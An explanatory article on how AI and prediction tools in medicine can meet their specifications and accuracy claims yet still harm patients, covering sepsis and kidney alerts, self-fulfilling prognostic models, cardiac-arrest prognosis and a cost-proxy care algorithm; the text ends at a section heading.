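# How AI tools that work correctly can still cause harm in medicine, education and children's products

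## What it means for an AI system to work and still cause harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) tool can do what its developer designed it to do, make no more mistakes than the developer said it would, and still leave patients, pupils or children worse off than they would have been without it. This differs from harm caused by an error, as when a face-recognition system matches a photograph to an innocent man. Safety engineers have studied harm from working systems for decades in chemical plants, aircraft and rockets. Such harm is harder to see in medicine and education, partly because there is no broken part to find.

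Kidney alerts in hospitals are a simple example. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 18 per cent of general inpatients and more than half of patients in intensive care. A short program can catch it early by alerting the doctor when blood tests show a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The program follows a fixed rule, without machine learning, so it is easy to check that it works correctly. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a trial of one such system, cites two earlier trials that found worse outcomes with alerts than with usual care. A randomised trial in 2021 found more deaths in non-teaching hospitals, and a trial in 2015 found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards. Both results come from subgroups of the trials' patients, where chance often produces odd results. Chen, Lee and colleagues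 (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury progressed less often where doctors received alerts, but more patients went on dialysis.

A program like this can be judged on whether it meets its specification (the description of what it should do), whether it is as accurate as its developer states, and whether using it makes people better off. A kidney alert can meet the first two standards while its results for patients are mixed, as they are in the pooled studies.

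An AI tool causes counterfactual harm when a person would have been better off had nobody used it. A patient who dies after an alert might have died anyway, so the death alone doesn't show that the tool caused harm. Counterfactual harm may be physical, such as an injury or a missed treatment, or psychological, such as distress or fear, though specialists dispute which harms count as safety matters.

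### Correct functioning

An AI system works correctly when it meets its specification, errs no more often than its stated error rate, and serves the purpose its developer intended. It malfunctions when it departs from its specification or stated performance.

The definition has to include the error rate because of how machine learning works. The specification of an ordinary payroll program fixes the right output for every input. Nobody can write such a specification for a program that learns to recognise tumours from thousands of past scans; if anyone could, the program would not need to learn. Developers instead test the finished model and state how often it is right, which serves much of the purpose of a specification.

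An error within the stated rate therefore counts as correct functioning. Suppose a developer states that a tool will wrongly flag 10 of every 100 healthy patients, and in use it flags nine. Each of the nine has received a wrong answer, perhaps with painful consequences, but repairing the tool will not help them because it is already working as promised. Any remedy lies in what doctors do with a flag, or in the decision to accept that error rate at all.

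A result below the stated performance is a malfunction, even if the code runs without errors. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the US rules on reporting device problems, every claim on the label is likewise part of the performance specification. Outside medicine, the company Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that the underlying model's training was suited only to academic writing. The National Law Review reported that independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53 percent. When the detector wrongly flags a writer as a cheat, the harm comes from a product that does not work. The FTC could therefore use a simple remedy, ordering Workado to stop making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

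An AI system used outside its intended purpose is neither functioning correctly nor malfunctioning. For example, if a person or organization gives a face-recognition system blurred photographs that its developer warned against using, the responsibility lies first with that person or organization.

### Accuracy in numbers

Developers report performance using several measures, and a tool can score well on one and poorly on another. A model sold by Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of hospital record software, shows how these measures are related. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by giving each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective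 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The table scales their results for the University of Michigan to 1,000 visits, with the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Model stays silent | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, in this case 25 of 41, or about 60 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83 per cent. A doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That figure, the positive predictive value, is 25 of 188, or 13 per cent. It is low because sepsis is rare, so the 163 false alarms among the 959 people without it far outnumber the 25 correct alerts.

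Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly here. The model is right in 821 of the 1,000 visits, while a program that never raised an alert would help nobody but be right in 959.

Sensitivity and specificity both change when the hospital moves the threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. At Michigan the AUC was 0.82, so the model gave the patient with the condition the higher score in 82 of 100 such pairs.

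A model is well calibrated if, of all the patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent risk, 40 per cent turn out to have the condition. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a true risk of 40 per cent now has 20 per cent on the chart. Calibration therefore matters most where somebody acts on the number itself, for instance by treating everyone above a fixed risk. A threshold that works at one hospital may also not suit another. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37.

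By the definition above, the second version of the sepsis model works. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 from its own tests, and Wong and colleagues found between 0.82 and 0.92. But between 74 and 87 of every 100 visits with an alert involved no sepsis. These false alarms are not malfunctions, but they may lead to needless tests and antibiotics, and they lead staff to ignore alerts. However, when the model was right, it typically flagged sepsis between one and seven hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected it. Whether these earlier warnings outweigh the harm from false alarms depends on patients' outcomes, which a study of predictions does not measure.

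The results also hold only under the developer's conditions. The researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet. This left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, which removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The stated accuracy of the model's first version has been disputed. Epic gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests on more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. A member of the team behind one of those tests conceded, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had counted a case of sepsis when the hospital billed for one, while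 his team had used a clinical definition, which he thought was the only meaningful one for patients. The model may therefore have been as accurate as stated under Epic's definition but not under the clinical one. Hospitals bought it to find sick patients, so the clinical definition is the fairer standard. By that standard the first version did not work as stated, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

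### Why reliability is not safety

Engineers have long known that a working component can play a part in an accident. The best-known advocate of this idea is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has worked on software in dangerous machinery since around 1980. She uses "reliability" to mean that a part consistently does what its specification requires, and "safety" to mean freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Engineers often treat the two as the same, and Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, uses a pressure tank to show why they should not. Raising a tank's burst pressure relative to its normal operating pressure makes it more reliable, but a rupture may then bring new dangers of explosion. The textbook chapter *Safety*, which retells the example for builders of machine-learning products, explains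 that thicker walls fail less often but at a much higher pressure, and so more violently. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that releases gas in time is less reliable as a vessel but safer as a system.

Leveson describes an accident at an English chemical plant in which the software worked as specified. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. The sensor, the computer and the valves had all met their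 specifications, but together they produced a hazard, which is a state of the whole system, including its people, that can lead to harm. Nobody had foreseen that freezing the controls at that moment would produce one.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is the more famous example, but a less clear-cut one. Its guidance units ran software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how that software led to the loss. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number that depended on that speed grew too large for the 16 bits of memory the software allotted to it. The number came from a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The specification required a guidance unit to shut down its processor on any such error, so the active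 unit did. The back-up unit, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

Two details are relevant to Leveson's argument. The back-up unit was a reliability measure meant for random hardware faults, and it was useless against an error that both units shared. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements. The supplier, in the board's words, "was only following the specification given to it".

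Leveson argues in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the software was perfectly safe in Ariane 4 and that only its new surroundings in Ariane 5 made it dangerous. She adds that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. That claim depends on how one classifies a flaw, and the classification is disputed in the Ariane case. The inquiry board described a design error in the software, while ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to "specification and design errors". Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, rejected both descriptions and treated the accident as a case study in system engineering. Ariane supports the view that safety depends on surroundings, but it is a weak example of software without a flaw, and the chemical plant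 is a better one.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. The first of the seven lessons he takes from Leveson is that high reliability "is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". He argues that AI safety research has concentrated on the model's data, objective and error rates. His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can adjust the model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. But if the police who use it already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next version. Correcting the model alone cannot break this loop. Developers who treat the source of the data and the officers' habits as part of the system have at least a chance of noticing it.

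A kidney alert is a component in this sense, and the ward around it is the system. Whether the alert is safe depends on who reads it, how busy they are and what they do next. Accuracy still matters, since a model that errs less often creates fewer chances for harm. In *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, Leveson writes, "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." That is broadly true of a gun or a valve, but the reliability of a machine-learning model also depends on its setting. The sepsis model's AUC, for example, differed from one health system to the next. A figure from one hospital is therefore weak evidence of a model's safety or reliability in another.

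Engineers in hazardous industries use "assurance" to mean justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its setting. They often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in that setting. An accuracy figure can be part of that evidence, but it is not enough on its own.

### Was the tool really working?

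A serious objection to focusing on AI systems that work is that a great many do not. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes scholars, journalists and policymakers for making a "functionality assumption" when they debate whether a product is fair, explainable or open to misuse without asking whether it does what its seller says. Research that trades accuracy against fairness, for example, presumes that the unadjusted model was accurate. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Discussing MIDAS as a powerful fraud detector with regrettable side effects would repeat the claims used to sell it.

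Assuming that a broken product works helps its seller, because people then debate whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Reasonable people may disagree about that when a product does work. When it doesn't, there is little to weigh, and ordinary consumer protection law may be enough to take it off the market, as the Workado order suggests.

Raji and colleagues sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 by type of failure, drawing on a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after deployment, or lacked the abilities their sellers described. The collection cannot show how often failures cause harm compared with working tools, because the researchers kept only cases in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology.

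Raji and colleagues also define failure more broadly than the definition of malfunction used above. They count a product as failing when its design did not suit the task or when it lacked a safety feature, and they put fatal crashes of Tesla and Uber cars in the second group. A tool can meet its specification and still have both defects. They acknowledge that functionality is hard to define. Fitness for the intended use is inadequate as a definition because some intended uses are impossible, the seller's own claims may set the standard too low, and the expectations of everyone affected cover nearly all of AI ethics. The narrower definition does let a developer's tool "function correctly" because the developer promised very little. That is acceptable as long as nobody assumes that a tool that functions correctly is harmless. The definition also separates tools that malfunction from tools that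 work correctly and still cause harm, and the two call for different remedies.

Their objection means that anyone who claims a working tool did harm must first show that the tool worked. That requires a statement of what the developer promised, a measurement by someone else that confirms it, and evidence that the tool was used for its intended purpose. Often one of these is missing. For example, the Educational Testing Service, an American non-profit, used voice recognition to look for cheating in English-language exams that foreign students had taken in the UK. It classed 58 per cent of more than 58,000 tests as invalid, and the British government began cancelling visas. Experts later put the method's error rate anywhere between 1 and 30 per cent. That range is too wide to tell whether students were harmed by the expected errors of a working system or by a system that did not work.

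Whether a tool works can also vary between one company's products and between hospitals that use the same product. Of the Epic models that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the one that warns of general deterioration performed about as well as Epic stated, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. The model for end-of-life care reached 0.76 against a stated 0.89. The deterioration model's AUC also ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in one hospital's surgical patients. A tool that works on average may not work on a particular ward, so it has to be tested there.

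## Survival predictions that decide who gets treatment

An outcome prediction model uses the records of earlier patients to estimate a patient's chance of some result, such as surviving the next six months. Doctors use these estimates when a treatment decision is hard. Hospitals and guideline writers often turn the estimate into a treatment rule by setting a threshold that determines which patients get a treatment.

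Some of these rules favour patients with a poor outlook. For example, doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors may reserve it for people with good prospects, as with ventilators in a pandemic. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile.

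Hospitals usually adopt a model because it predicted well in a validation study. But a model built from past records estimates how patients fared under the care they received at the time, while a treatment decision depends on how much difference the treatment would make. Suppose two patients each have a 40 per cent chance of surviving with treatment. Without it, the first would have a 20 per cent chance and the second would still have a 40 per cent chance. Only the first benefits from treatment, but a model trained only on treated patients gives both the same forecast. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) adds that deployed predictions "themselves act as interventions", because they affect decisions and decisions affect outcomes.

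### A model that picks the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case from cancer care to show how an accurate model can do harm. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to treat only the patients expected to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers then build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours get worse forecasts because these tumours are more aggressive, so the centre stops treating them.

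However, van Amsterdam and colleagues assume, citing a 1966 study, that fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The new rule therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help and continues it for those it does not help. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's predictions distinguish the two groups better than before.

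In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half have slow tumours, and 60 per cent of these patients survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast tumours, and 40 per cent survive six months with treatment but only 20 per cent without it. The hospital currently treats everyone, so a model that fits its records perfectly predicts a 60 per cent chance of survival for patients with slow tumours and a 40 per cent chance for those with fast tumours. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted chance is above 50 per cent.

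| | Treatment for everyone | Treatment only above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours (forecast 60%) | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast tumours (forecast 40%) | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| All survivors | 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent, while the AUC rises. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with equal forecasts counting as half. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one. Under the old policy, 60 per cent of survivors had slow tumours and 60 per cent of those who died had fast ones, so the model ranks 36 per cent of pairs correctly and ties on 48 per cent, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under the new rule, these shares rise to 75 and 67 per cent, so the model ranks 50 per cent of pairs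 correctly and ties on about 42 per cent, which gives 0.71. The hundred extra deaths all occurred among patients with poor forecasts, so each one raised the AUC.

### When harm and a good AUC go together

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new rule than under the old policy. They call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. That definition is broader than the usual meaning of a self-fulfilling prediction, which is one that changes decisions in a way that brings about the predicted outcome. A model that every doctor ignores has an unchanged AUC, so it too would count as self-fulfilling under the technical definition.

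The main result concerns a simple setting in which the model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only one of the two groups, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the rule favours patients with good forecasts and the treatment never worsens a group's chances, the model is always self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if the rule takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. A hospital that used to treat everyone and now withholds a useful treatment from patients with poor forecasts therefore has a model that is both harmful and self-fulfilling. These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC before deployment does not rule out harm.

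To check whether a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling without extreme assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied how common the feature was and how strongly the feature and the treatment affected the outcome. Such models also appeared with moderate treatment effects, and in some runs the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Because the simulations used no patient data, they cannot show how often this happens in hospitals.

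In this setting, anyone who knows the old policy and which patients the new rule favours can tell whether the rule helped from whether the AUC rose or fell.

| New rule treats | Old policy treated | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with poor forecasts | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
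| Patients with poor forecasts | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In every row, only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart. In the radiotherapy example, patients with good forecasts keep receiving treatment and their outcomes stay the same. The gap can widen only if patients with poor forecasts do worse, so a higher AUC means harm. If the hospital had previously treated no one and the rule gave treatment to patients with good forecasts, a wider gap would mean those patients had improved.

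A falling AUC can thus be a sign that a model is helping patients. Suppose the invented hospital at first treats no one, and 60 per cent of patients with slow tumours survive, compared with 20 per cent of those with fast tumours. It then uses the model to find the patients in most danger and gives them radiotherapy. Survival in the fast group doubles to 40 per cent and overall survival rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but the AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it even though it was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this pattern "beneficial self-defeating". They suggest that it might help explain poor results such as those from an early outside test of Epic's sepsis model, since doctors who act on an alert may prevent the outcome that the model predicted. They offer no evidence that this happened, and the dispute over how to define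 sepsis is another explanation for the low figure.

### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

Checking the model's calibration, by comparing its forecasts with results in each group, would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example. After deployment, the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival, but only 20 per cent of them survive. Its forecast for slow-growing tumours remains correct. However, researchers report calibration much less often than discrimination.

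However, the discrepancy alone does not show that the rule did harm. In the hospital that began by treating no one, the model predicted a 20 per cent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 40 per cent survived once they received radiotherapy. The forecast was again wrong by 20 percentage points, this time because the treatment worked.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general point. For any group of patients, the change in survival equals the change in the share who get treatment multiplied by the effect of the treatment. In the radiotherapy example the share fell from 1 to 0 and the treatment raised survival by 20 points, so survival fell by 20 points. If a model is calibrated on the old records, its forecast for each group equals the old survival rate. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the forecast also equals the new rate, so the two rates are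 the same and the product is zero. Either the group's treatment did not change, or it changed where treatment makes no difference. A model that stays calibrated has therefore had no effect on the outcome it predicts, though it might still have spared some patients a useless treatment.

These proofs depend on the simple setting. Real models use many features, and doctors normally decide whom to treat partly from the same signs that the model uses. A new rule may then change treatment in several groups at once, and the AUC no longer shows who gained and who lost. The calibration theorem is also weaker when different kinds of patients share a forecast. Suppose that everyone with a 40 per cent forecast loses a treatment that greatly helped half of them and hurt the other half just as much. Survival in that group stays at 40 per cent, so the model still looks calibrated, although the rule harmed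 one half and helped the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such extensions to later work and recommend their table only for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without a proper test. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a rising AUC can accompany extra deaths, yet regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI after deployment centre on predictive performance.

### Models that learn from their own effects

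Developers commonly respond to poor calibration by updating the model on recent records. In the invented hospital, this would make matters worse. In the recent records, 20 per cent of patients with fast tumours survive, so the updated model forecasts 20 per cent. Calibration is perfect again, the AUC is still 0.71, and the threshold still excludes the same patients. Anyone who sees only the new records will find an accurate model and a group of patients who seem too ill to treat.

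Researchers call this kind of loop performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that alter the data they are meant to describe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant its model rates as risky, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. In a contrasting example, a model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients and prevent some readmissions, which makes those predictions wrong.

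In ordinary machine learning, the aim is to find the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model, so the formal theory replaces this measure of error with the performative risk, PR(θ). If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it, PR(θ) is the model's average error on data drawn from D(θ).

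A low performative risk means the forecasts match the world the model helped to create, which may be a worse one. The error here is the squared difference between forecast and result, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. In the invented hospital, the average error is 0.24 while everyone gets radiotherapy. It falls to 0.22 once the rule takes effect and to 0.20 after the update, because deaths among patients with fast tumours have become more predictable. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related tension in the field between making accurate predictions and steering people towards good outcomes.

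A model can also cause harm by staying the same while medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. Stem-cell transplant patients might fall below that threshold. If ECMO later became safer for them, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

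### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Past treatment can also make a patient look safer than they are. The best-known case comes from a 1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home (Cooper et al., 1997). Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, and other colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one method had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

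In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals regarded their condition as dangerous and often admitted them straight to intensive care, where they received extra treatment. The rule that classed them as low-risk was therefore correct about what happened under existing care, but using it to send them home would have removed the treatment that made them low-risk.

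In this case the forecast would have been wrong, because patients the model expected to live would have died. Monitoring would probably have caught the error, but only after the deaths. No such deaths occurred, because the researchers noticed the rule and chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network they could not inspect for similar patterns. The case is good evidence that an accurate model can learn a dangerous association.

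### Life support after cardiac arrest

The best evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts in real patients comes from people in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Once the heart is beating again, doctors spend several days examining reflexes, brain activity, scans and blood tests to judge how badly the brain is damaged and estimate the chance of recovery. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can then find out whether the forecast was wrong. Doctors make most of these forecasts without AI, but a forecast from an AI tool would affect the outcome in the same way.

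A forecast can bring about a death without making anyone worse off if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a prophecy "operative" because it changes only how the outcome comes about, and calls one that changes the outcome itself "transformative". The two look the same in hospital records, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know what happens to similar patients who stay on life support.

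South Korea and parts of Italy provide that comparison, because doctors there rarely withdraw life support. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors withdrew life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The researchers matched as many of them as possible with Korean and Italian patients of similar age, condition and test results. Six months later, at most one of the 298 patients with a Korean match was living independently, compared with 55 (18 per cent) of the matched Koreans. Of the 166 matched Italians, 43 (26 per cent) were living independently.

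European guidelines list several findings that predict a poor outcome, and 303 of the 497 patients had at least two of them. No matched patient with two or more findings recovered well in any country. Some with fewer than two did, and the guidelines regard the outlook for this group as uncertain. The forecast was therefore very reliable for patients with two or more findings, but withdrawal may have prevented some good recoveries among the others.

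The comparison has weaknesses. The trial patients mostly had arrests with a presumed cardiac cause, whereas the Korean and Italian registries included arrests of every kind. Doctors may also have noticed things missing from the records, in which case the matched patients were healthier than they seemed. Among all eligible patients, including those who stayed on life support, 31 to 32 per cent had a good outcome in both settings after matching. That is somewhat reassuring, but withdrawal for neurological reasons affected fewer than a fifth of the trial patients, so even several dozen lost recoveries would have changed the overall rate by only a few percentage points.

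A small German study supports the finding about clear signs. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors continued life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Single tests could be wrong. In the first week, for example, 5 of 29 tested patients who later did well had absent reflexes in the pupils and corneas. But no patient with two or more unfavourable markers within 14 days did well, although with only 33 good recoveries, the study could have missed rare exceptions.

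For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked specialists to judge whether patients who had died might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. In 64 per cent of these cases, at least one reviewer gave the patient a 1 per cent or better chance of waking and leaving hospital. All the reviewers agreed on this in only 16 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent they all put the chance below 10 per cent. Their estimates may be too low, because they knew the patients had died and had formed their judgement in hospitals where a poor forecast usually ends in death. The study shows how uncertain many of the forecasts were, but it cannot show how many patients would have lived.

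Withdrawing treatment also has benefits that a count of lost recoveries leaves out. In the study by Lagebrant and colleagues, all the patients with two or more bad signs whose treatment was withdrawn died. Of their matches, 15 per cent in Korea and 25 per cent in Italy were alive at six months, all with severe disability. Whether an earlier death was worse for these patients depends on what they would have wanted. Elmer and colleagues accept that a family can reasonably choose to stop treatment even when recovery is possible, provided it has a reliable forecast.

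The current European guidelines reduce the danger by making the rule less automatic. *The neurological phoenix* summarises them as telling doctors to wait at least 72 hours, require at least two signs that agree, and keep observing patients whose outlook is uncertain. Waiting gives doctors a chance to find out that a forecast was wrong, which they would not have if they acted on a single threshold.

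Machine learning could bring the problem back. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. Nobody knows whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. Developers have often recorded deaths after treatment was stopped as poor outcomes. A model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment, and a doctor who consults it sees earlier doctors' pessimism presented as if it were an independent opinion.

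Leaving out the uncertain patients does not solve this, because those who remain are not typical. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but acknowledges that this gives the model less to learn from. Shen and colleagues instead used the specialists' estimates that Elmer's team had collected as imperfect substitutes for the missing outcomes. They found that models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes could make quite different predictions for the uncertain patients. Making a model agree better with the specialists generally made it less accurate on the known cases. An AUC from the known cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a model predicts outcomes for the uncertain patients, for whom doctors most need a forecast.

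### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues propose predicting what would happen to a patient under each available treatment, an approach known as prediction under intervention. In the invented hospital, such a model would predict a 60 per cent chance of survival for patients with slow tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast tumours, it would predict 40 per cent with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without. The hospital could then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours and continue giving it to those with fast ones. Survival would stay at 50 per cent and half the patients would avoid the side effects, as the experts had wanted.

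British doctors use QRISK, a model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, to help decide who should take statins. It does not predict how that risk would change if the patient took the drug, improved their diet or did nothing. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that ordinary prediction models commonly get the direction of a blood-pressure drug's effect wrong. This is probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at risk, so taking one is associated with higher risk. Asthma came to be associated with lower risk in the pneumonia records in a similar way.

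One correction is to fix the drug's effect in the model at the value found in randomised trials. This works for a first visit but fails at the second. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts a drug and returns with 130. The model lowers the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the lower pressure, so it counts the same benefit twice. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to enter 140, the last value before treatment. For patients who might combine several drugs and changes of habit, they use an ordinary prediction model for the first visit and a separate causal model for everything that changes afterwards. They tested the methods on the records of 4 million people in the UK. With the two models combined, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 0.1 percentage points.

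That figure describes risk under the treatment people actually received. Forecasts for other treatments rest on assumptions that the records cannot fully test, including assumptions about which factors cause which. Models that make these forecasts need data from large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even then, only a trial that gives the model to some doctors and not others, ideally a cluster randomised trial, can show whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

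When developers cannot build such a model, they can at least tell doctors how past patients were treated. *2-Step Agent* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a mathematical example. A doctor correctly believes that a treatment adds one point to a patient's outcome. A perfectly calibrated model forecasts a score of 2, one point more than the patient's condition alone would explain. The extra point reflects the treatment that past patients received, but the doctor wrongly assumes that they received less than the standard amount. The doctor therefore concludes that the treatment does harm and withholds it, and the patient loses a point. If the developer had disclosed the average past treatment, the same forecast would have confirmed the doctor's original belief.

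Prediction under intervention is harder for cardiac arrest. Nobody can randomly assign comatose patients to lose life support, and in most countries hardly any patients with a poor forecast stay on it for long. Evidence about the effects of continued treatment has to come from places such as South Korea, where these patients are kept on life support longer, from hospitals that agree to delay withdrawing it, or from specialists' guesses.

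## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate each patient's care, and clinics set aside extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets one. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in Science in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used tools.

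As with radiotherapy, the hospital needs to know how much each patient would gain. That is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain most. But insurance records don't measure need directly, so the developers trained this tool to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost served as a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters.

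Predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because sick people cost more to treat and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

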